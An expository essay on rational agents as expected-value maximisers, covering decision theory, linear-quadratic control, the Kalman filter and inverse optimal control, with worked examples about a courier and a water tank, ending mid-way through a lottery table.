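# Rational agents as maximisers of expected value: the case for a single objective function and its limits

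## What does it mean to maximise the expected value of an objective function?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or should choose, when they are unsure what will result. Its standard account describes an agent's goals by a single function that gives a number to every possible outcome, and rational choice as picking the option whose outcomes have the highest average number. Control engineers, statisticians, economists and AI researchers all work with versions of this account.

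Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* traces the idea to the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and Christiaan Huygens worked out fair prices for bets. Huygens, for example, priced a game that pays three or seven shillings, with equal chances, at five shillings. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) then replaced the money with a measure of its worth to the person who gets it.

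The claim that rational agents maximise expected value can mean that they behave as if they maximise it, that they calculate expected values internally, or that they ought to maximise it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. How well each claim is supported may also depend on whether the agent is a person, a rat, a firm or a trained neural network.

### The parts of a decision

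An agent, in the broad sense used here, is anything that chooses among options based on information about the world. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts" and includes corporations, nations and thermostats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reserves the word for things capable of deliberation, usually individual people. The broad sense is more useful for asking which agents the account fits, because the narrow one excludes some candidates by definition.

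Suppose a courier with one parcel to deliver has two options, Route A and Route B. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B crosses a railway line. It takes 20 minutes if the crossing is open, which has probability 0.8, and 60 minutes if it is shut, which has probability 0.2.

An outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. If the courier cares only about time, there are three outcomes here: arrival after 20, 30 or 60 minutes. If the courier also minds getting wet, "arrival after 20 minutes" is incomplete because it leaves out whether the courier got wet. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description of an outcome is incomplete whenever the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it.

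A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Route B is a lottery, and so is route A, which has a single outcome with probability 1. The probabilities may be objective, like the 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a given ticket from 10,000, or they may be degrees of belief, like a patient's confidence that an operation will go well. Moscati notes that decision theorists speak of choice "under risk" in the first case and "under uncertainty" in the second. The courier's 0.8 could come from the railway's records or from a hunch, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

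To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, and to be indifferent is to rank the two level. An objective function $f$ gives each outcome a number, and the expected value of an option $a$ is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, f(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes option $a$. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read that "if" when a choice is a sign of some fact about the world without causing it. Nothing in the courier's case turns on this, because choosing route B neither opens the crossing nor gives any hint about whether it is open.)

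Suppose the courier wants to minimise expected travel time. Route A takes an expected 30 minutes and route B takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28, so route B is better. Now suppose the customer is leaving in 45 minutes and nothing matters except catching them. The objective is then 1 for arriving within 45 minutes and 0 otherwise. Route A has an expected value of 1 and route B has 0.8, so route A is better. The facts about the roads are the same in both cases, so the better route changes only because the objective does.

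They also respond differently to news about the crossing. The courier who counts minutes should switch to route A once the chance of an open crossing drops below 0.75, where both routes average 30 minutes. The courier with the deadline should stay on route A unless the crossing is certain to be open, in which case the two routes are equally good.

So far the courier has made a single choice, but most agents face many situations and need a policy, which is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. If a radio in the depot reliably reports whether the crossing is open, the courier can adopt the policy "take B if it is open, otherwise A". Its expected time is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes, which is shorter than that of always taking B. The policy also always meets the deadline, but so does always taking A, so the radio doesn't help a courier whose objective is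 to meet the deadline. The value of information therefore depends on the objective too. A policy can also include random choices. Russell credits the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort with the observation that a player in a game may have to act randomly to avoid being second-guessed.

Different fields have different names for the function. In Russell's summary, control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards and economists maximise utility. These are all the same kind of object. Multiplying the courier's minutes by −1 turns a cost to minimise into a score to maximise, and route B still wins because −28 is higher than −30. The functions differ in where their numbers come from. An engineer writes down a cost function for a machine to minimise. A reward arrives at each step of a task, and the agent maximises a total over time.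 A utility function comes from the agent's own preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. A dispatcher's cost function for couriers may therefore not match any courier's utility function.

### Why a ranking is not enough

If the courier knew in advance how long each route would take, ranking 20 minutes above 30 and 30 above 60 would be enough to choose a route, and any numbers in that order would lead to the same choice. When the times are uncertain, the ranking is no longer enough, and the choice can depend on which numbers are used.

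A third courier minimises the expected *square* of the minutes, perhaps because customers forgive a short wait and remember a long one. The expected square is 900 for route A and 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 3,600 = 1,040 for route B, so this courier chooses A. The courier who counts plain minutes chooses B, even though both rank the three arrival times in the same order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry without the umbrella has utility 10, walking dry with it 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The entry compares such rankings with the Mohs scale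 of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. Those numbers record only which mineral scratches which, so any other rising sequence would serve as well. An average of Mohs numbers has no meaning because it depends on the arbitrary choice of sequence.

Expected values require a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius is an example. Its zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but whether one temperature difference is twice another doesn't depend on them. Similarly, changing an agent's utility function from $f$ to $af + b$, with $a$ positive, doesn't affect its choices. If the courier counts in seconds and adds five minutes for parking, the routes score 2,100 and 1,980 seconds instead of 30 and 28 minutes, and the courier still chooses route B.

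We can observe only what an agent prefers, so the usual way to measure how much better one outcome is than another is to look at the agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. For example, we can ask each courier what chance of an open crossing would make route B exactly as good as route A. The one who counts minutes answers 0.75, and the one who counts squared minutes answers about 0.84. Each answer is the value that courier gives a 30-minute arrival, on a scale where a 60-minute arrival is 0 and a 20-minute arrival is 1. The real chance of an open crossing, 0.8, lies between the two answers, so the first courier prefers route B and the second prefers route A.

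This method assumes that the agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions on preferences under which a scale of value with this property must exist.

Bernoulli had already seen that people who rank outcomes the same way can value them on different scales. Everyone prefers more money to less. A ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing has an average payout of 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought a very poor man who held this ticket would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

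### As if, inside, and ought

Suppose the dispatcher watches one courier take route A every day for a month. The record fits the deadline objective and the squared-minutes objective equally well. It also fits a courier who learned route A first and has never considered route B.

The representation claim is only that the agent chooses as if maximising some function. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook treatment of the economists' model, describes utility as a marker of where an option stands in the agent's ranking: "It is not something people seek or accumulate." A utility maximiser in this sense is someone who never picks an option when they rank another available one above it. The claim is useful when the function predicts new choices. For example, the dispatcher learns something if a function fitted to the courier's past choices also predicts the next one correctly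 after the odds at the crossing change.

The mechanism claim is the stronger claim that something inside the agent stands for outcomes, their values and their probabilities, and combines them to produce the choice. Representing an agent as maximising expected utility does not establish this. Thoma points out that the theorems show only that an agent with orderly preferences *can* be represented this way. Other representations may fit the same preferences, so a further argument is needed to show that this one captures the agent's real beliefs and desires. A better fit to human behaviour does not establish the mechanism either. Prospect theory, which psychologists developed to capture how people depart from expected utility, is usually considered more psychologically realistic, but Moscati argues that it too is best understood as an "as-if" model.

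Experiments can reveal something about mechanism by changing the situation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the standard test for telling a goal from a habit. A rat learns to run through a maze to water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it was after the water. If it keeps going, habit is the more likely explanation. The dispatcher could run the same kind of test by dropping the deadline and seeing whether the courier ever tries route B. A change of route would show that the outcome matters to the courier, but not that the courier multiplies anything by 0.8.

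Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested behaviour and internals separately in one language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They had it move through grid mazes to a goal square and compared its moves with those of an optimal policy. The share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and denser, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. A pure shortest-path objective does not predict how the model responded to a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

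The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long, and the model's actions broadly matched them. This is decent evidence that the model represents where it is going, but it isn't evidence either way about expected values, because every move in these mazes had only one possible result, so there was nothing to average.

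Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind of test can measure goals objectively. They observe that if a cheese-seeking mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal search. The same play may also fit both the goal of winning a tennis match and the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right for the representation claim, which is only about fit, but it looks too hasty for the claim about mechanism. Whether a rat keeps running to where the water used to be does not depend on anyone's choice of model, even if the exact content of its goal stays vague.

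The third claim is a norm that an agent *ought* to choose the option with the highest expected value. This norm can hold even if both of the other claims are false. People's decisions often depart from what expected-utility theory predicts, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this does not settle how they should decide. The norm also does not require anyone to calculate. A courier who follows the rule "never risk the crossing when there is a deadline" does what the deadline objective requires without any arithmetic. Thoma adds that the theory could be a good standard for judging choices but still be bad advice, if people work out expected utilities badly and do better with rules of thumb.

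The norm also covers only means, so it doesn't determine whether the courier should care about minutes or deadlines, or about the customer at all. Even so, it is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

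What the norm "maximise expected utility" demands depends on what utility is. For a realist, utility measures something in the agent's mind, such as strength of desire. An agent can have desires of definite strengths and still fail to act on them properly, so the norm is advice that someone could ignore. For a constructivist, utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. Thoma points out that this has an odd consequence, since an agent whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions need only act on them, and an agent whose preferences violate the conditions has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists therefore usually apply the norm to the preferences themselves, requiring that a utility function could represent them.

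Philosophers tend to treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists tend to treat them as mere representations. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the psychological reading is better for describing agents but the normative use of the theory needs the economists' reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even on description, and argues that people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should still read the preferences in these models as facts about choice. That reading has at least a practical advantage for a rat or a firm, which cannot report how strongly it desires anything, because an observer has little evidence beyond its choices.

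## How does a controller turn an objective into action?

We have to infer the objective of a rat or a firm from its choices, but engineers usually start with an objective, normally written as a cost function to minimise, and derive from it a policy for a machine to follow. Control theory studies how to derive such policies, and one of its central examples, the linear-quadratic regulator, is simple enough to solve by hand. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied the reverse problem of which rules could have come from an objective of this kind, and found that some workable rules could not have.

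### States, actions and costs

A control problem has four parts: the states the system can be in, the actions the controller can take, the dynamics (how a state and an action produce the next state) and a cost for each step. The objective is to minimise the total cost over time.

The state has to contain everything about the present that bears on the future. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) gives the positions and velocities of a mechanical system as a typical example. Before 1960, engineers mostly described a machine by how its output responded to its input. Kalman put the state at the centre of the description, and a controller's policy could then be a rule for choosing an action based on the state.

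If chance plays a part, the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state. The model is a Markov decision process when those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This condition is less restrictive than it looks, because the state can include anything from the past that matters. For example, if a van overheats after an hour's driving, the modeller can add the engine's temperature to the state.

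The lecture notes *LQR notes* model the task of balancing an upright pendulum. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular speed, and the action is a torque. The dynamics are a linear approximation that holds near the upright position, and the cost grows with the squares of the deviation and the torque.

### From a long plan to a single choice

Suppose the courier from the earlier example takes route B and reaches the railway crossing after 10 minutes. If the crossing is open, the customer is another 10 minutes away. If it is shut, waiting and then driving on takes another 50 minutes, but turning back and taking route A takes only 40. A courier who wants to minimise expected travel time should decide what to do at a shut crossing before choosing a route. Turning back is faster, so route B takes an expected 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 26 minutes, compared with 28 for a courier who had to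 wait.

Once the courier knows the figure of 40, the details of the trip back no longer matter to the choice at the depot. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed this way of working into a general method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come when the system is in state $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

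This is the Bellman equation, where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, scales down later costs, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. For an agent that collects rewards, the minimum becomes a maximum.

The equation reduces a plan over many steps to a series of one-step choices, because $V(s')$ already includes the consequences of everything after the next step. This works because the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the state that follows the first action. Otherwise the agent could lower the total by switching to a better continuation.

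The saving can be large. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences to compare. If the system has 100 states, working backwards takes 20 × 100 = 2,000 two-way comparisons, and it yields the best action in every state instead of one fixed sequence. (Many real problems have far too many states even for this.)

### A regulator solved by hand

Suppose a pump controls the water level in a tank. Let $x$ be the number of centimetres by which the level exceeds its target, and let $u$ be the number of centimetres the pump adds, or drains if $u$ is negative. Then $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$. Each step incurs a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$, so doubling a deviation or an action quadruples its contribution. The task never ends, and there is no discounting.

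Doubling the starting level and every later action would quadruple every cost, so the lowest total cost must be proportional to $x^2$. Call it $Px^2$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$Px^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 \right]$$

The expression in brackets is lowest where its slope with respect to $u$ is zero, so $2u + 2P(x+u) = 0$ and $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x$. Substituting this action into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ gives $P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}$, or $P^2 = P + 1$. The positive solution is about 1.618, so the best action is about $-0.618x$.

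If the water starts 10 cm too high, the pump drains 6.18 cm, then 2.36 cm of the remaining 3.82 cm, and so on, for a total cost of about 161.8. Draining all 10 cm at once gives a total cost of 200, with 100 for the starting level and 100 for the action. Draining half the excess at each step gives a total cost of about 166.7.

The linear-quadratic regulator extends this to any system with dynamics $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$ and a cost of $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ per step. Now $x$ and $u$ may be lists of numbers, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the prices of deviations and actions. The best action is still proportional to the state, $u = -Kx$, where

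$$K = (R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA, \qquad P = Q + A^\top PA - A^\top PBK$$

The second equation is a Riccati equation, and $P^2 = P + 1$ is its simplest case. Bernhard and Deschamps give two conditions that together guarantee a solution that keeps the system stable. From any state, some sequence of actions must bring the system to zero, and every part of the state must eventually affect a quantity that the objective penalises. Without the second condition, the optimal rule may let an unpenalised quantity grow without limit.

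Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Optimality*, gives two reasons for an objective to penalise actions. Actions use energy, and drastic actions are often undesirable in themselves. In Li's example of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, a rule that aims only to reach the target quickly can push the system so hard that the model the rule is based on stops being accurate.

Neither reason determines the exact weights, and engineers often adjust them until the behaviour looks right. Zhang and Ringh (2023) say in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* that objectives are usually chosen by trial and error. Similarly, Bernhard and Deschamps say that macroeconomists are generally more interested in well-behaved policies than in minimising any particular index. In such cases the objective is mainly a tool for shaping behaviour, and it may not accurately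 describe what anybody wants.

The finished controller doesn't need to contain the objective either. The engineer can minimise the objective beforehand and work out the number, −0.618, by which the pump has to multiply the level. The pump then behaves as if it were doing the minimising itself.

### When noise changes the rule and when it doesn't

Suppose rain and leaks change the level by a random amount $w$ at each step, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of everything else. The expected cost after the next action is now

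$$E\left[P(x+u+w)^2\right] = P(x+u)^2 + P\sigma^2$$

The term linear in $w$ averages to zero. The noise adds a cost of $P\sigma^2$, or about $1.618\sigma^2$, per step. This extra cost doesn't depend on $u$, so the best action is still $-0.618x$. Since the task has no end, the total cost is infinite, and engineers compare average costs per step instead.

Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* derives the same result for matrices. The noisy problem has the same recursion as the noiseless one, with a constant added. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that the best unconstrained rule doesn't depend on how the disturbances are distributed, provided their mean is zero. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, because the controller can act as if every disturbance were certain to take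 its average value.

A change in the odds at the crossing could change the courier's best route. The regulator's best control rule, by contrast, is the same with or without noise, because its cost is quadratic, its dynamics are linear and the noise simply adds to the state.

For example, suppose the pump delivers $u$ multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 1, so that larger actions bring larger errors. The equation for $P$ becomes $P^2 = 2P + 1$, so $P$ is about 2.414 and the best action shrinks to about $-0.414x$. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the general formula for the rule, which includes the variance of the noise.

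A different attitude to risk can change the action in the opposite direction. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes a regulator that minimises the expected value of an exponential function of the total cost, which gives extra weight to unlikely outcomes with a very high cost. Suppose the tank's controller minimises the expected value of exp(0.1 × total cost), the noise is additive and Gaussian, and many steps remain. The best action is about $-0.72x$ when the noise variance is 1 and about $-0.88x$ when it is 2, so the engineer has to recompute the rule whenever the variance changes.

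### Acting on an estimate

So far the controller has had the exact state, but real controllers usually have only imperfect measurements of it. The general solution is to replace the state with a probability distribution over states, which the controller updates after each action and measurement. This distribution contains all the information past measurements give about the current state, so it can serve as the state in a new Markov decision process with its own Bellman equation. The new problem is much larger, because even two states have infinitely many possible distributions.

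The linear-quadratic regulator avoids most of this difficulty if the noise is Gaussian and the measurements are linear in the state. The optimal rule is then the ordinary one applied to the expected state given the measurements, as in the formulas of DTU Compute's *Linear quadratic-Gaussian regulator* (2026). This result, which Bernhard and Deschamps call the separation and certainty equivalence theorem, lets an engineer design the regulator and the estimator separately.

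The standard estimator is the Kalman filter. Suppose the controller's estimate of the tank's excess is 10 cm with a variance of 4, and a gauge with an error variance of 12 reads 16 cm. The filter gives the reading a weight of 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25 and moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards it, to 11.5 cm. The pump then drains 0.618 × 11.5, or about 7.1 cm. The estimate's remaining variance of 3 doesn't affect the action, but it adds an amount to the expected cost that the pump can't reduce.

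In other problems, an agent's actions can affect what it learns. A courier might drive past the crossing just to see whether it is open, and a rule based only on the average expected delay would leave out the value of checking.

*The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972) explains how engineers apply the theory to nonlinear, uncertain systems. They first plan an ideal course as if there were no uncertainty. They then build an estimator to track how far the real system has strayed from that plan, and a linear regulator to correct the deviations. Athans calls the approach "suboptimal" but recommends it because the full Bellman equation is too big to solve. The quadratic cost here measures deviations from the plan, which may come from a different objective.

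### Planning again at every step

Another common approach, receding-horizon control, is to plan a limited number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again from the resulting state. Replanning lets the controller respond to disturbances that the previous plan didn't account for.

In the tank example, the controller's action depends on how many steps ahead it looks. If it looks one step ahead, counting the cost of its action and of the level that follows, it minimises $u^2 + (x+u)^2$ and chooses $-0.5x$. Looking two steps ahead gives $-0.6x$, and three gives about $-0.615x$, close to the $-0.618x$ it would choose with no limit on how far ahead it looked. A controller that made a three-step plan and stuck to it would multiply the current level by $-0.615$, $-0.6$ and $-0.5$ in turn. A receding-horizon controller carries out only the first step of each three-step plan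 before making a new one, so it multiplies by $-0.615$ every time.

This makes its objective harder to infer from its behaviour. The one-step planner always removes half the excess. So does an unlimited planner whose penalty per step is $x^2 + 2u^2$, because its equation is $P^2 = P + 2$, which gives $P = 2$ and an action of $-0.5x$. Someone watching the water level could not distinguish a short-sighted controller that gives pumping a weight of 1 from a far-sighted one that gives it a weight of 2.

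### Which rules are optimal for some cost?

Kalman's *When Is a Linear System Optimal?* (1964) starts with a given control rule and examines whether any quadratic cost function would make it optimal. Control theorists call this the inverse problem of optimal control.

Suppose the tank's pump always overcorrects, with $u = -1.2x$. The level lands below the target by a fifth of the original excess, then above it by a twenty-fifth, and settles quickly. But the action $-0.8x$ would leave the level just as far from the target, on the other side, with less pumping. The overcorrecting rule is therefore not optimal for any objective that treats high and low levels alike and penalises pumping.

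The same thing can happen without overcorrection. Consider a system in continuous time, $\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$, where a positive $a$ means that deviations grow if left alone. The rule $u = -kx$ turns this into $\frac{dx}{dt} = (a-k)x$, so it stabilises the system when the gain $k$ is larger than $a$. Suppose the cost is the integral of $qx^2 + ru^2$ over time, with $q \geq 0$ and $r > 0$. The Riccati equation is then

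$$2aP - \frac{P^2}{r} + q = 0$$

and the optimal gain is $k = P/r$. Substituting $P = rk$ and rearranging gives the ratio of prices that a given gain implies:

$$\frac{q}{r} = k(k - 2a)$$

Take $a = 1$. A gain of 3 implies $q/r = 3$, so it is optimal when the cost function weights squared deviations three times as heavily as squared actions. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the system, but it implies $q/r = -0.75$. A negative weight would reward deviations from the target, so no cost function of the permitted form makes this gain optimal.

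A direct comparison confirms this. If the system starts at $x = 1$ and $r = 1$, a gain of 1.5 has a total cost of $q + 2.25$ and a gain of 2 has a total cost of $q/2 + 2$. The higher gain has the lower total cost for every $q \ge 0$. The lower gain starts with a smaller action, but the deviation lasts so much longer that the actions add up to more.

Kalman's general result is a condition on how the feedback loop responds to signals of different frequencies. For a controllable system with a single input, a stabilising rule $u = -Kx$ is optimal for some cost of this form exactly when

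$$\left|\,1 + K(i\omega I - A)^{-1}B\,\right| \geq 1 \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega$$

The quantity between the bars is the return difference. If you cut the loop where the action enters the system and feed in a wave of size 1, the return difference is the wave that goes in minus the wave that comes back. Roughly, if its size falls below 1 at some frequency, the feedback amplifies disturbances at that frequency instead of reducing them.

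In the scalar case, the squared magnitude of the return difference is $\frac{\omega^2 + (k-a)^2}{\omega^2 + a^2}$. This is at least 1 exactly when $k(k-2a) \ge 0$, which agrees with the formula for the weights. At zero frequency with $a = 1$, the return difference has magnitude 2 for a gain of 3 and 0.5 for a gain of 1.5.

So the claim that a controller is optimal for a cost of the form $qx^2 + ru^2$ can be false, which makes it informative. It stops being informative if the cost may also include the product of $x$ and $u$. A gain of 1.5, for example, then minimises the non-negative quadratic cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, but this cost only penalises departures from the rule $u = -1.5x$. If any objective is allowed, a similar construction makes every policy optimal for some objective. Calling a controller optimal is therefore informative only if we also state which objectives were allowed.

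Later work extends Kalman's question to nonlinear systems and finds similar limits. Hallinan, Watson and Lestas (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control and Passivity-Based Design for Converter-Based Microgrids*, use a theorem that requires the action to push the system towards lower values of some cost-to-go function, and they note that a stabilising rule may not have this form. For small power grids, they look for local controllers that keep the network stable and minimise a network-wide cost.

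*Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) gives a formula that strengthens an existing stabilising rule to make it optimal. The designer chooses the penalty on actions, and the construction determines the penalty on the state. If the penalty on actions is proportional to the square of the action, the formula doubles the rule's output. This explains the two gains above, since doubling 1.5 gives 3, and the construction recovers the same penalty ratio of 3.

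Krstic (2026), in *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control*, does something similar for a population of predators and prey, where the action is the rate of harvesting predators. This rate can't be negative, and some harvesting must continue even at the target, so penalising the square of the rate would make little sense. Let $X$ be the prey and $Y$ the predators, both scaled so that the target is 1. Harvesting at the rate $Y^2/X$ stabilises the populations, and the stronger rule $Y^3/X^2$ is also optimal for a cost function that Krstic derives. This cost function is useful for showing that the rule has the good properties of an optimal one, but it wasn't chosen in advance and isn't the goal that the harvesting serves.

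### Several objectives, one behaviour

A rule that is optimal for one permitted cost function may also be optimal for others. The scale of any objective function is arbitrary, so researchers usually fix it before trying to recover $q$ and $r$. Even then, the rule may be optimal for more than one cost function.

Zhang and Ringh give an example with two state variables, which can be read as the velocity $v$ and position $p$ of a cart. At each step the velocity changes by $u$ and the position changes by $v$. One possible cost is $p^2 + u^2$. Another is

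$$p^2 + \alpha(v^2 + 2pv) + u^2$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They look like different objectives, since only the second mentions velocity. But the next position is $p + v$, so $v^2 + 2pv$ is just the next squared position minus the current one. When these differences are added up over time, all the intermediate positions cancel. For any path that ends at the target, the extra terms contribute $-\alpha$ times the square of the starting position, which the controller can't affect. Both costs therefore lead to the same rule, however long anyone watches the cart.

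For tasks with a fixed end, an observer has more information about the objective, because the best rule changes as the end approaches. Zhang and Ringh contrast their own result with earlier work that recovered the cost function in this case. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) provides an index that, when positive, guarantees a unique cost function within the permitted class once the scale is fixed. The choice of class matters here too. In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao and Hu (2025) warn that cost functions recovered from a rule may include a time-varying penalty on action or a state cost that is sometimes negative.

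*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) treats whether a suitable cost function exists and how to reconstruct it as separate problems, and it computes an approximate cost function when none fits exactly. A researcher can therefore fit a cost function to a controller that isn't optimal for any cost function in the class, so the result is evidence of optimality only if the fit is good.

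Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out how much remaining ambiguity in the objective matters for controllers that replan at every step. If the state and the action are single numbers and the cost may include linear as well as squared terms, the controller's rule for choosing actions is a straight line. Two numbers describe that line completely, but the cost has three unknown coefficients even after its scale is fixed, so no amount of data about the controller's actions can determine all three.

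Predicting behaviour is easier. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that fit the observed actions imply the same action at any state on the line through two observed states, on the plane through three, and so on. In the one-number case, two different observed states are enough to predict the action everywhere. Outside the region the observations span, the costs can imply different actions, and the researchers give an upper bound on the error.

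These guarantees assume that the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, likewise held the dynamics fixed in stating when two objectives lead to the same rule. If the dynamics change, objectives that used to give the same rule may give different ones. Suppose the cart's position now changes by only half its velocity at each step. The extra terms in the second cost no longer cancel, and by Zhang and Ringh's condition the two costs call for different rules. An observer can't tell which of the two costs the controller is minimising just by watching the original cart, but can find out by altering the cart in this way and letting the controller re-optimise.

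## When can preferences be represented by a single utility function?

Kalman started with a control rule and looked for a cost function that would make it optimal. Similarly, decision theorists start with an agent's ranking of lotteries and look for a utility function whose expected value would produce that ranking. A representation theorem gives conditions under which such a function exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem is the best known, and its conditions are four axioms about preferences.

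### The four axioms

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prizes are holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. We write $p \succsim q$ if the agent finds lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$. Strict preference, $p \succ q$, means that $p \succsim q$ holds and $q \succsim p$ doesn't. Indifference, $p \sim q$, means that $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim p$ both hold.

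The mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ is a lottery that plays $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise. If $p$ is a certain trip to Bangkok, $r$ is an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the mixture gives Bangkok with probability 0.6 and each of the other cities with probability 0.2. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about these final probabilities, not about how many draws determine the prize.

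Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries $p$ and $q$, so that $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$. It excludes preferential gaps, in which the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which is better. For every $r$ and every $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1,

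$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \,\succ\, \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$$

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, adds a matching condition for indifference, that if $p \sim q$, the two mixtures are equally good. The theorem needs the strict condition as well. An agent who ranks a guaranteed trip to Amsterdam last and is indifferent among all other lotteries satisfies the condition for indifference and the other three axioms. But no utility function fits, because the expected utility of an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff would be lower than that of a guaranteed trip to Cardiff, and the agent is indifferent between the two.

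Continuity means that if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, some probability $\alpha$ makes the agent indifferent between $q$ and the mixture of the better and the worse lottery:

$$q \sim \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$$

So however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble containing it if its chance were small enough. Many people think they would never risk their lives for \$10, but according to the encyclopedia, the same people would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a \$10 bill they had dropped.

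The theorem is that, with finitely many outcomes, preferences over all the lotteries satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o) \,\geq\, \sum_o q(o)\,u(o)$$

It is easy to see that an agent who ranks lotteries by their averages satisfies the axioms. Mixing two lotteries with $r$, for example, multiplies both averages by $\alpha$ and then adds the same amount to each, so the higher one stays higher. Getting from the axioms to the function takes more work. (Whether agents have good reason to obey the axioms is a separate question.)

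### Building a scale for three outcomes

The proof shows how to construct $u$. Suppose the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The worst outcome, Amsterdam, gets a utility of 0, and the best, Cardiff, gets 1. Continuity guarantees that the agent finds some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets a utility of 0.75.

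Now consider two lotteries:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery $L$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lottery $M$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

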